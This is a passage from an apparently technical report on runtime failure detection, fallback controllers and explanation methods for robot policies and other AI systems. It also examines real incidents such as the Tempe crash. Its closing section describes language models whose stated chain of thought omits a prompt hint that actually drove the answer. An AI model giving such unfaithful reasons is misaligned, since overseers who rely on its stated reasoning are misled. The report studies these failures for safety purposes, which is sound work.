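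On the real arm, the AUROC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because the real tasks were more varied. When π0-FAST fails in simulation, its arm usually makes unstable movements and drifts out of the picture, so failures on different tasks produce similar features. A plot of the features from the real tasks showed no common region for failures. SAFE's lead of 0.04 over the best alternative on the unseen real tasks is also smaller than the typical variation between choices of held-out tasks.

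In the LIBERO-10 tests, the simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing run continues to the time limit. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this clue by comparing the scores of all runs of a task at the point where the shortest run ended.

### Requiring two signs of trouble

SAFE needs recorded failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that uses only successful runs. It warns when an observation is unfamiliar and uncertainty about the next actions is also high.

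Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar an observation is. It feeds the policy's image features into a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The two networks' outputs match closely on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference is used as the score.

The researchers measure uncertainty about actions by sampling many action chunks for the same observation, dividing the space of positions into cells and computing the entropy of the samples' distribution over the cells. Entropy works better here than variance. If 32 sampled motions split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the variance is large, but the policy has two clear plans and the entropy is only 1 bit. If they instead spread evenly over 16 cells between left and right,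 the variance is smaller but the entropy is 4 bits, and many of the motions would hit the obstacle.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so a brief peak has little effect. It predicts failure only when both sums are high, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and varied demonstrations can make the policy briefly uncertain even in a successful run.

The tests covered five tasks, with a separate policy and detector for each. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. None of the policies was a VLA. The researchers changed the conditions in 1,090 of the 1,540 test runs, for example by using blocks of a different size, but they did not test the detectors on unseen tasks.

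On average, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised no warning in 65% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. However, the average weights every task equally, and the two real tasks had only 20 test runs each. On the three simulated tasks, with 1,500 runs, FIPER averaged 0.70, and an existing method did at least as well on each, though not always the same one. Requiring both signs also added almost nothing on these tasks, since the balanced accuracy of the action score alone was within 0.01 of FIPER's on each. Requiring both helped more on the real tasks, raising balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.85 on the rope and from 0.80 to 0.96 on the chair, but these gains amount to a few runs.

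Römer and colleagues also tested a detector that warns when either score is high. They combined both rules with three kinds of threshold. Two of them, a band like SAFE's and a constant, limit false alarms over a whole run. The third is looser and treats each step separately.

| Warning rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Whole-run band | 72% | 16% |
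| Both scores high | Whole-run constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores high | Step by step | 91% | 35% |
| Either score high | Whole-run band | 98% | 82% |
| Either score high | Whole-run constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score high | Step by step | 100% | 95% |

In the bottom row, the detector catches every failure but is nearly useless because it warns in almost every run. The researchers chose the third row for FIPER. They used performance on the test tasks to pick the threshold type and window length, both for FIPER and for the methods they compared it with, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

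### Disagreement between plans and between models

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) computes two scores that take little compute and warns if either is high. One is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its training data. The other measures how much the policy's consecutive plans disagree. The policy plans a chunk of several actions at a time, but the robot carries out only the first part before the policy plans again, so the rest of the old chunk overlaps with the new one. If the old chunk had the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps and the new one has it at 10, 7 and 4, the average disagreement is 5 centimetres. Dividing by the 6 centimetres that the new plan covers gives 0.83, so a mismatch counts for more when the robot is making small, precise movements.

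The researchers smooth this second score heavily, giving each new value a weight of 10% and the previous smoothed score a weight of 90%. A single change of plan with a mismatch of 0.83 therefore raises the score by only 0.083, but ten in a row raise it to about 0.54.

The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy, and on a simulated benchmark with altered scenes. The measure of detection quality was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a detector can catch most failures and few of its warnings are false. The combined detector often matched methods that need 32 sampled chunks per step, and it slowed the policy by only 1–2%.

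The benefit of combining the scores is less clear. Averaged over the twelve pairings of real task and policy, the overlap score alone reached 0.89 and the combination 0.86. With π0.5 on a kitchen task, the overlap score reached 0.99, the feature distance 0.62 and the combination 0.74. When either score can trigger a warning, a poor one can make the combination worse than the good one alone. On the drawer task, however, the feature distance did better than the overlap score, and engineers may not know beforehand which score will suit their task. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

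Lee and Har compare a policy with four slightly altered copies of itself, which takes less compute than a true ensemble. Each copy has small random changes to some of its weights, and these changes stay fixed for the whole run. All five policies compute action chunks from the same random noise, so any disagreement comes from the weights. The failure score is the variance among the five chunks, averaged over recent steps. The robot executes only the original policy's actions.

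In one test, π0.5 ran 6,000 times on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects, changes their appearance or alters the surroundings. The new method predicted failures with an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for FIPER's action score and 0.74 for random network distillation. But the results varied widely between the 12 sets of tasks. The new method scored 0.96 in one set with moved objects and 0.64 in another, and FIPER's action score did better than the new method in half of the sets.

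The methods ranked differently on a real robot that had learned to put a green cup in a box and was then tested with a black one. In 50 runs, 20 of which failed, random network distillation reached 0.95, the altered copies reached 0.86, and FIPER's action score came last at 0.72. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar features may coincide with failure more often when the robot has a single task in a constrained setting.

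The method needs no training, but the size of the weight change must be tuned. The best size was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real robot fell to 0.40, which is worse than chance. The tuning used 10 recorded failures, so the method still needs some failure data.

### How early the warnings come

Römer and colleagues score failure detectors with a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit for a caught failure the later the warning comes. A detector that warns at the first step of every run scores 0.5, and so does one that waits until the end, even if it makes no mistakes. FIPER scored 0.65, and the best earlier method scored 0.60. When FIPER caught a failure, its warning came on average 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run. Lee and Har's warnings came later, 56% of the way through the run in simulation and 51% on the real robot,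 though the two studies used different tasks and policies.

Gu and colleagues compared the timing of SAFE's warnings with when people watching recordings of failed runs said they would have stepped in. SAFE often warned earlier. For π0-FAST in simulation, it had flagged 40% of the failures by the end of the first step. A warning that early must come from the task, the scene or the policy's first reaction to them, since the robot has not yet done anything wrong. Hathidara's agent could similarly recognise hard tasks at its first step.

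The human-labeled failure times are also uncertain. If a robot froze or kept missing an object, the annotators waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure. If a run looked fine but ran out of time, they marked its last moment. A detector can therefore raise an alarm before the labeled time without predicting any physical event.

A warning halfway through a run may be too late if the robot has already dropped a glass. On Lee and Har's real robot, each chunk has 16 actions and the score averages the last five chunks. If the robot moves at 30 steps per second, the rate at which the researchers recorded their data, each chunk lasts about half a second and the average covers almost three seconds. Averaging over that long works for detecting that a robot is stuck, but it is too slow for a sudden dangerous movement.

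### What the thresholds guarantee

Conformal thresholds set on successful runs limit false alarms among later successful runs from the same distribution, but they do not limit missed failures. A detector whose score did not depend on the robot at all could satisfy the guarantee and still miss nearly every failure.

Even the limit on false alarms often does not cover the conditions in which a detector is meant to work. Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones. False alarms stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three. Lee and Har state that their guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, but their detector is meant to work in changed ones.

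For FIPER, the theorem covers the two whole-run thresholds but not the step-by-step threshold that performed best. Each real-robot task had only ten calibration runs. The rank rule for conformal thresholds gives a finite constant threshold from ten runs only if engineers set the false-alarm limit to at least 1 in 11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, and on the real robots only the 10% limit meets this condition. They also trained the unfamiliarity score on the calibration runs, although they note that the theorem strictly requires separate ones.

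The rule for combining scores also affects the guarantee. If each score has a false-alarm limit of 5%, a detector that requires both to be high also stays within 5%. A detector that warns when either is high could reach 10%, so engineers would have to halve the limit for each score to stay within 5%. But a detector that requires both scores to be high misses every failure that either score misses.

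A limit on false alarms is also easy to mistake for the probability that a flagged run will fail. Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure with nominal confidence 1 − α, but α only limits how often successful runs trigger a warning. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of runs, and a detector catches 90% of the failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, it raises 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its warnings are correct, even though 1 − α is 95%.

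Engineers could bound missed failures by the same ranking argument, but they would need failed runs. Suppose they have 99 failed runs that are exchangeable with the next failure, and they set a constant threshold at the lowest of the 99 peak scores. The detector then misses the next failure only if that failure's peak score is lower than all 99, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100. The threshold may be so low that most successful runs also trigger an alarm. The failures must also be representative of those in use. Römer and colleagues say that such a bound would require failure data, which they deliberately do not assume are available. Collecting failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the possible kinds of failure are too varied to cover. Gu and colleagues had 390 failures on the real arm, so they could have calculated a bound for failures like those, but they used only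 successful runs to set their thresholds.

### Short tasks and rare failures

In all four studies, the robots moved or manipulated objects in short attempts. On Gu and colleagues' real arm, a run lasted at most 500 control steps. A failure usually meant that the robot did not finish in time. For the black cup, Lee and Har counted a run as failed if the robot had not finished after 35 chunks or if someone stopped it for safety. With these labels, a robot that knocks over a glass and then finishes its task may count as a success, while one that harmlessly freezes counts as a failure. A safety case would instead need labels based on harm, and probably a detector trained or tuned on them.

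The number of failures is also small. Each of Gu and colleagues' real-robot tests on unseen tasks contained 90. If a detector had caught all 90, its true miss rate could still have been about 3%. As with the travel agent's bookings, showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 caught failures in a row. A policy that causes serious harm once in 10,000 runs would need about 30 million runs to produce that many. Engineers can provoke failures more quickly by changing the objects or the scene, as Gu and colleagues did. But as with tests of novelty detectors, they can provoke only the kinds of failure they foresee.

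## What the system does after a warning

In the studies of robot policies, a failure counts as caught as soon as the detector raises a warning. In real use, a warning prevents harm only if something safer takes over in time. This fallback can be a simpler controller, a safe stop or a person. It can also fail, and using it has a downside even when the warning was false.

### When to abstain

A system abstains when it withholds its output and leaves the case to the fallback. Abstaining more often usually lowers the error rate on the remaining cases but reduces how many cases the system handles. Model B from the calibration example gets 10% of cases wrong if it handles all of them. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, it handles 80% of cases and gets 1% of those wrong.

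C. K. Chow studied this trade-off for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. If p is the probability that the output is right, L the cost of a wrong output and c the cost of abstaining, the system abstains when

(1 − p)L > c, which means p < 1 − c/L.

For example, if a wrong booking costs a traveller $300 and answering a question takes time she values at $5, the travel agent should ask whenever its confidence in a booking is below 98.3%.

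The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this probability is usually unknown in real systems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed badly with poor estimates. In the question-answering audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 98.4%, but only 81% of its answers were right. A travel agent this overconfident would book without asking, at an average cost of $57 per booking.

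The estimate does not have to be exact, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, so the threshold is 80%. The decision is then the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. This tolerance disappears when errors are catastrophic. If an error is a million times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 99.9999%, and engineers would need millions of cases to check that outputs above it are right often enough.

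### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Consider a controller that fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is any occasion on which it has to act. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms on 1% of good outputs. Over 100,000 demands, the expected numbers are:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

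Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. Catching every failure would raise that share only to one in eleven. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of good outputs would raise it to almost half.

If every alarm triggers a safe stop, the system stops about eleven times as often as it would have failed. If each demand takes a minute and each stop takes ten minutes to clear, the system would spend about a tenth of its time stopped.

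If a person has to respond to the alarms instead, eleven out of twelve checks find nothing wrong, and the person may stop checking. An operator who dismisses half of the alarms without looking misses 45 of the 90 failures that the monitor detected, in addition to the 10 that it didn't detect.

Engineers faced this problem with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that pilots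 would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash.

Even correct alarms can overwhelm people. Johann Schumann, who worked on the confidence tool for NASA's F-15, told Muehlhauser in an interview that the pilots of a Qantas A380 received about 400 messages after an engine exploded. Some contradicted each other, and some would have been dangerous to follow. The pilots had time to work through them, but the operator of a fast-moving controller might not have.

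### Switching while recovery is still possible

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and his F-16 went into a dive, falling more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system projected the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and acted when that path came too close to the terrain, without having to determine why the pilot was not responding.

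Hobbs and colleagues call this approach runtime assurance, and it works the same way when a neural network replaces the pilot. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can trust, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second. The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

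A car approaching a wall illustrates the condition. With a speed v, a distance d to the wall and a maximum deceleration a, the car can still stop if

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop. If an obstacle is closer than that, the car is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything. The monitor must therefore switch to braking before the car gets that close, allowing for the distance it covers before the brakes take effect.

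Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system to balance a motor-driven pendulum upright. A neural network controls the motor, with a conventional controller as the backup. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and their rates of change. The index is 0 when the pendulum is at rest upright and 1 at the edge of the region from which the researchers estimate that the backup can recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back when the index falls to 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. When a researcher pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup brought it back.

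The protection depends on an accurate estimate of the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues tested points along the region's edge in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup never failed. They acknowledge that this is not an absolute guarantee. A bad command could also carry the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. To prevent this, the monitor would have to simulate one step ahead. The researchers left this out because computing time was limited and the problem never arose in their experiments.

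A cautious estimate also has a drawback, because the backup takes over when it does not need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) reduces these unnecessary takeovers for mobile robots by calculating the safe region for current conditions and choosing among several backups. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by checking its plans during operation. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

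### Watching the state or the network

In these designs, the switch responds to the physical state and does not use the network's confidence. This suits a safety case because the argument does not depend on how the network works. Hobbs and colleagues note that a more complex main controller does not make the monitor and backup harder to verify, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they update that controller. Nesti and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates and novelty detectors as possible additional triggers but leave them to future work.

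The two kinds of trigger respond to different problems:

| Situation | Physical-state trigger | Confidence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The network confidently steers towards the edge of the recoverable region | Switches | No warning |
| The network is unsure, but the aircraft is far from any hazard | No switch | Warns early, perhaps unnecessarily |
| The travel agent is unsure which of two affordable flights the user wants | No switch | Asks the user |
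| The perception network confidently overlooks a pedestrian | No switch | No warning |

A physical trigger needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable states. Engineers can calculate one for a pendulum, but they couldn't write one down that would catch booking the wrong flight within the user's budget. A confidence trigger can work without such a boundary, but nothing guarantees that confidence will be low when the output is bad.

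In the last row, both triggers fail for the same reason. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach and switches if any overlaps an obstacle. The monitor can only do this for obstacles that the sensors and perception software have reported. A confidence estimate on the perception output could help by making the monitor treat a doubtful object as an obstacle, but this would also cause more false alarms.

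### Asking a person for help

When a system is unsure what a person wants, it can ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold set by split conformal prediction on 400 scenarios with known answers. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

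For example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both exceed a threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration scenario by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. A threshold based on these scores covers the whole task, just as a threshold based on each flight's largest error covers the whole flight.

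In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given. The target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 38% of trials without help and 74% with KnowNo. But with KnowNo it asked for help on 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby almost all the time.

KnowNo compensates for a worse language model by asking more questions. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with the older GPT-3.5. A stricter target also leads to more questions. With 400 calibration scenarios, the robot would ask every time if the target failure rate were below 1 in 401.

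The guarantee covers the choice of plan, provided that the person always answers correctly. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. If people had answered wrongly in 5% of the food-sorting trials in which the robot asked, up to another 4.6% of all trials would have failed.

### The Tempe crash

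On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
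|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

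Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring harder or more sudden braking than the system's limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she was looking down towards her phone. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. Its design did not permit hard braking just to soften an impact,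 so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

When the system recognised the emergency, the pedestrian was about 22 metres away, too close for the car to stop within the limits Uber had set. These capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within them, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, the distance it travels in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The pedestrian was about 107 metres away when the system first detected her.

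A simpler fallback, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, might have prevented the death, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors were ideal, so these results are probably optimistic.

A confidence monitor might have been able to use the changing classifications as a warning four seconds earlier, but engineers can't judge that without knowing how often classifications also change when nothing is wrong, and one crash can't establish that rate. Uncertainty about the object was also only one of the problems. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The crash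 is much stronger evidence about the fallback, because Uber reduced false alarms by delaying the response and relied on a person whom the system did not alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### The San Francisco power outage

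In December 2025, a power failure disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that social media videos showed several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the outage caused a spike in requests that created a backlog. In some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area and had the cars pull over and park.

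A help desk that can handle occasional requests may fall behind when they all arrive at once. For example, a fleet of 1,000 cars might normally send 100 requests an hour to a team that can answer 600. If an outage makes every car send one request an hour, the backlog grows by 400 an hour, and after one hour a new request has to wait 40 minutes. The average rate over a year would not reveal this. A waiting car can also cause more trouble for others. A commentator for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed robotaxis blocking one another and noted that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

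Waymo introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but whether it also increases errors depends on how often the checks had stopped a car from making a mistake. In its account, Waymo does not say how often this happened, how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited, or whether a confidence estimate or a fixed rule triggered the requests. The outage shows that a fallback can fail when many cars need it at once, but it did not test whether the cars can recognise their own errors.

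### When no fallback is safe

A car can usually stop somewhere safe, although the middle of a junction is a bad place to do it. Since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that fly it in a safe circle, as well as backups that keep a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A circling aircraft uses up fuel, so it still has to land eventually. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tests its version of Simplex on a neural controller for an artificial pancreas. Switching off such a device is also a treatment decision, because the patient's blood sugar can rise dangerously if it stops delivering insulin.

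The fallback can be the more dangerous option. For example, Auto GCAS does not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre. The cost of abstaining in Chow's rule then varies from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes this cost depend on the input. The system then needs an estimate of the fallback's risk as well as its own.

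The monitor in the base-rate example shows how much this matters. It left 10 failures per 100,000 demands without a warning and raised 1,089 alarms. If the fallback takes over after every alarm and its failures are as harmful as the controller's, the total number of failures is:

| Fallback's failure rate after an alarm | Failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| No monitor or fallback | 100 |
| 1% | 21 |
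| 5% | 64 |
| 10% | 119 |

If the fallback fails after more than about 8% of alarms, the system is safer without the monitor, because the controller's own output is wrong after only about 8% of alarms. Engineers have to measure the fallback's failure rate in the situations that trigger alarms. Its failure rate in ordinary conditions may understate the risk, since fog that confuses a landing network also makes it harder for a pilot taking over to see the runway.

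## Explanations of single outputs

A person who takes over after a warning, or who has to decide whether to follow an output, may want to know why the network produced it. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Local explanations come in several kinds:

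| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Input attribution | A heat map of the parts of a camera picture that most affected a steering command |
| Influential training examples | The training pictures that did most to shape the network's response to this one |
| Similar past cases | Earlier approaches to a runway that resemble this one |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the picture that would have changed the command |
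| Stated reasons | A travel agent's message that it chose a flight because it is non-stop |

These explanations are meant to show people how an output came about so that they can judge whether to trust it. None of them gives a probability that the output is right.

### Dividing an output among three features

A widely used attribution method adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a simple controller decides how hard a car brakes from three yes-or-no features: whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the car is going fast and whether the road is wet. Its rule, in metres per second squared, is

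braking = 2 × obstacle + 4 × obstacle × fast + 1 × wet.

The controller brakes at 7 when all three features are present and at 0 when none is. To divide the 7 among them, the method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the output:

| Order | Obstacle adds | Speed adds | Wet road adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, speed, wet road | 2 | 4 | 1 |
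| Obstacle, wet road, speed | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Speed, obstacle, wet road | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed, wet road, obstacle | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Wet road, obstacle, speed | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Wet road, speed, obstacle | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

The averages are the attributions. They always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, but they depend on which baseline the engineer chooses. If the baseline is a fast car on a dry, empty road, the attribution is 0 for speed and 6 for the obstacle.

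With three features, the method needs the controller's output for eight combinations. With 20 features, it needs more than a million, so engineers estimate the averages from a sample. For images, they often use gradients instead, which measure how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes.

### Faithful, plausible and right

The attributions in the braking example follow exactly from the controller's rule, but they do not show whether the rule is good. The wet road made the car brake harder. To judge this response, an engineer has to know that tyres grip less on a wet road, so braking harder may make the car skid and it should brake earlier instead.

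McDermid and colleagues likewise distinguish between describing how a model arrives at an output, which explanation methods do, and supplying good reasons for that output, which they do not. A feature has a large weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training. To find out whether it deserves that weight, one has to ask the people who chose the data and the training goals. An output can also be wrong even when the network uses the right features. For example, a landing network may use only features of the runway and still estimate the runway's angle incorrectly.

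In other cases the description itself is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the output. According to the paper, a model's stated reasoning can fail this standard by including something that played no part in that process or by leaving out something that did. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful.

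Suppose the travel agent books a non-stop flight and gives "non-stop" as its reason, but it would have booked any flight that the airline's page labelled "recommended". The reason is plausible and the user may be happy with the flight, but next time the label may be on a flight with two stops. An engineer can test the explanation by removing the label and running the agent again. If the booking changes, the stated reason left out something that mattered. Most tests of faithfulness also change something and check the output, because nobody can simply look up what a large network computed, although researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out.

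### Planted shortcuts

Networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to that answer. Explanations have exposed some of these shortcuts, as when Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used the attribution method LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also help an engineer who does not know what the shortcut is.

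The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. For a network that estimates age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital's tag to the training images of all prepubescent children. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also planted these shortcuts in knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They treated the network as defective if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the class associated with the cue, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved, for every cue and every class.

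They then produced heat maps with four gradient-based methods and compared each one with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On their similarity scale, unrelated images score close to 0, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. The results for pictures with the hospital tag were:

| Method | Hand X-rays, defective network | Hand X-rays, clean network | Dogs, defective network | Dogs, clean network |
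|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag for both defective and clean networks. In the dog pictures the difference was small, and with the plain gradient the clean network's map matched the tag better than the defective network's did. An engineer who suspects the tag and relies on these maps could therefore easily reject a good network.

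An engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of clean and defective networks on ordinary pictures. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. The maps from those other methods did differ, but an engineer normally has no clean network to compare with, and a heat map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. None of the four methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

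Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines, such as a clinical sign or the hospital tag. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it could not detect the blur. When the researchers tested only other concepts, the clean and defective networks looked alike. Ranking training examples by their influence revealed a cue only if the researchers chose a picture that contained it.

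Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told others nothing. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Defective model, not warned | Defective model, warned |
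|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the defective model, but only those who had been warned and used TCAV rejected it. The influential examples made people equally doubtful about the clean model, so these examples did not help anyone tell the two models apart.

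*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. Even if explanations contain usable information about a shortcut, an engineer still has to notice it. As with novelty detectors, testing for a problem is far easier when somebody has thought of it.

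### Reasons that language models state

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a software agent, this is the most convenient explanation because the user can read it directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for such reasoning to be faithful. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing it must change the answer. In a typical failure, researchers add a misleading hint to the prompt and the model switches to the hinted answer, but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

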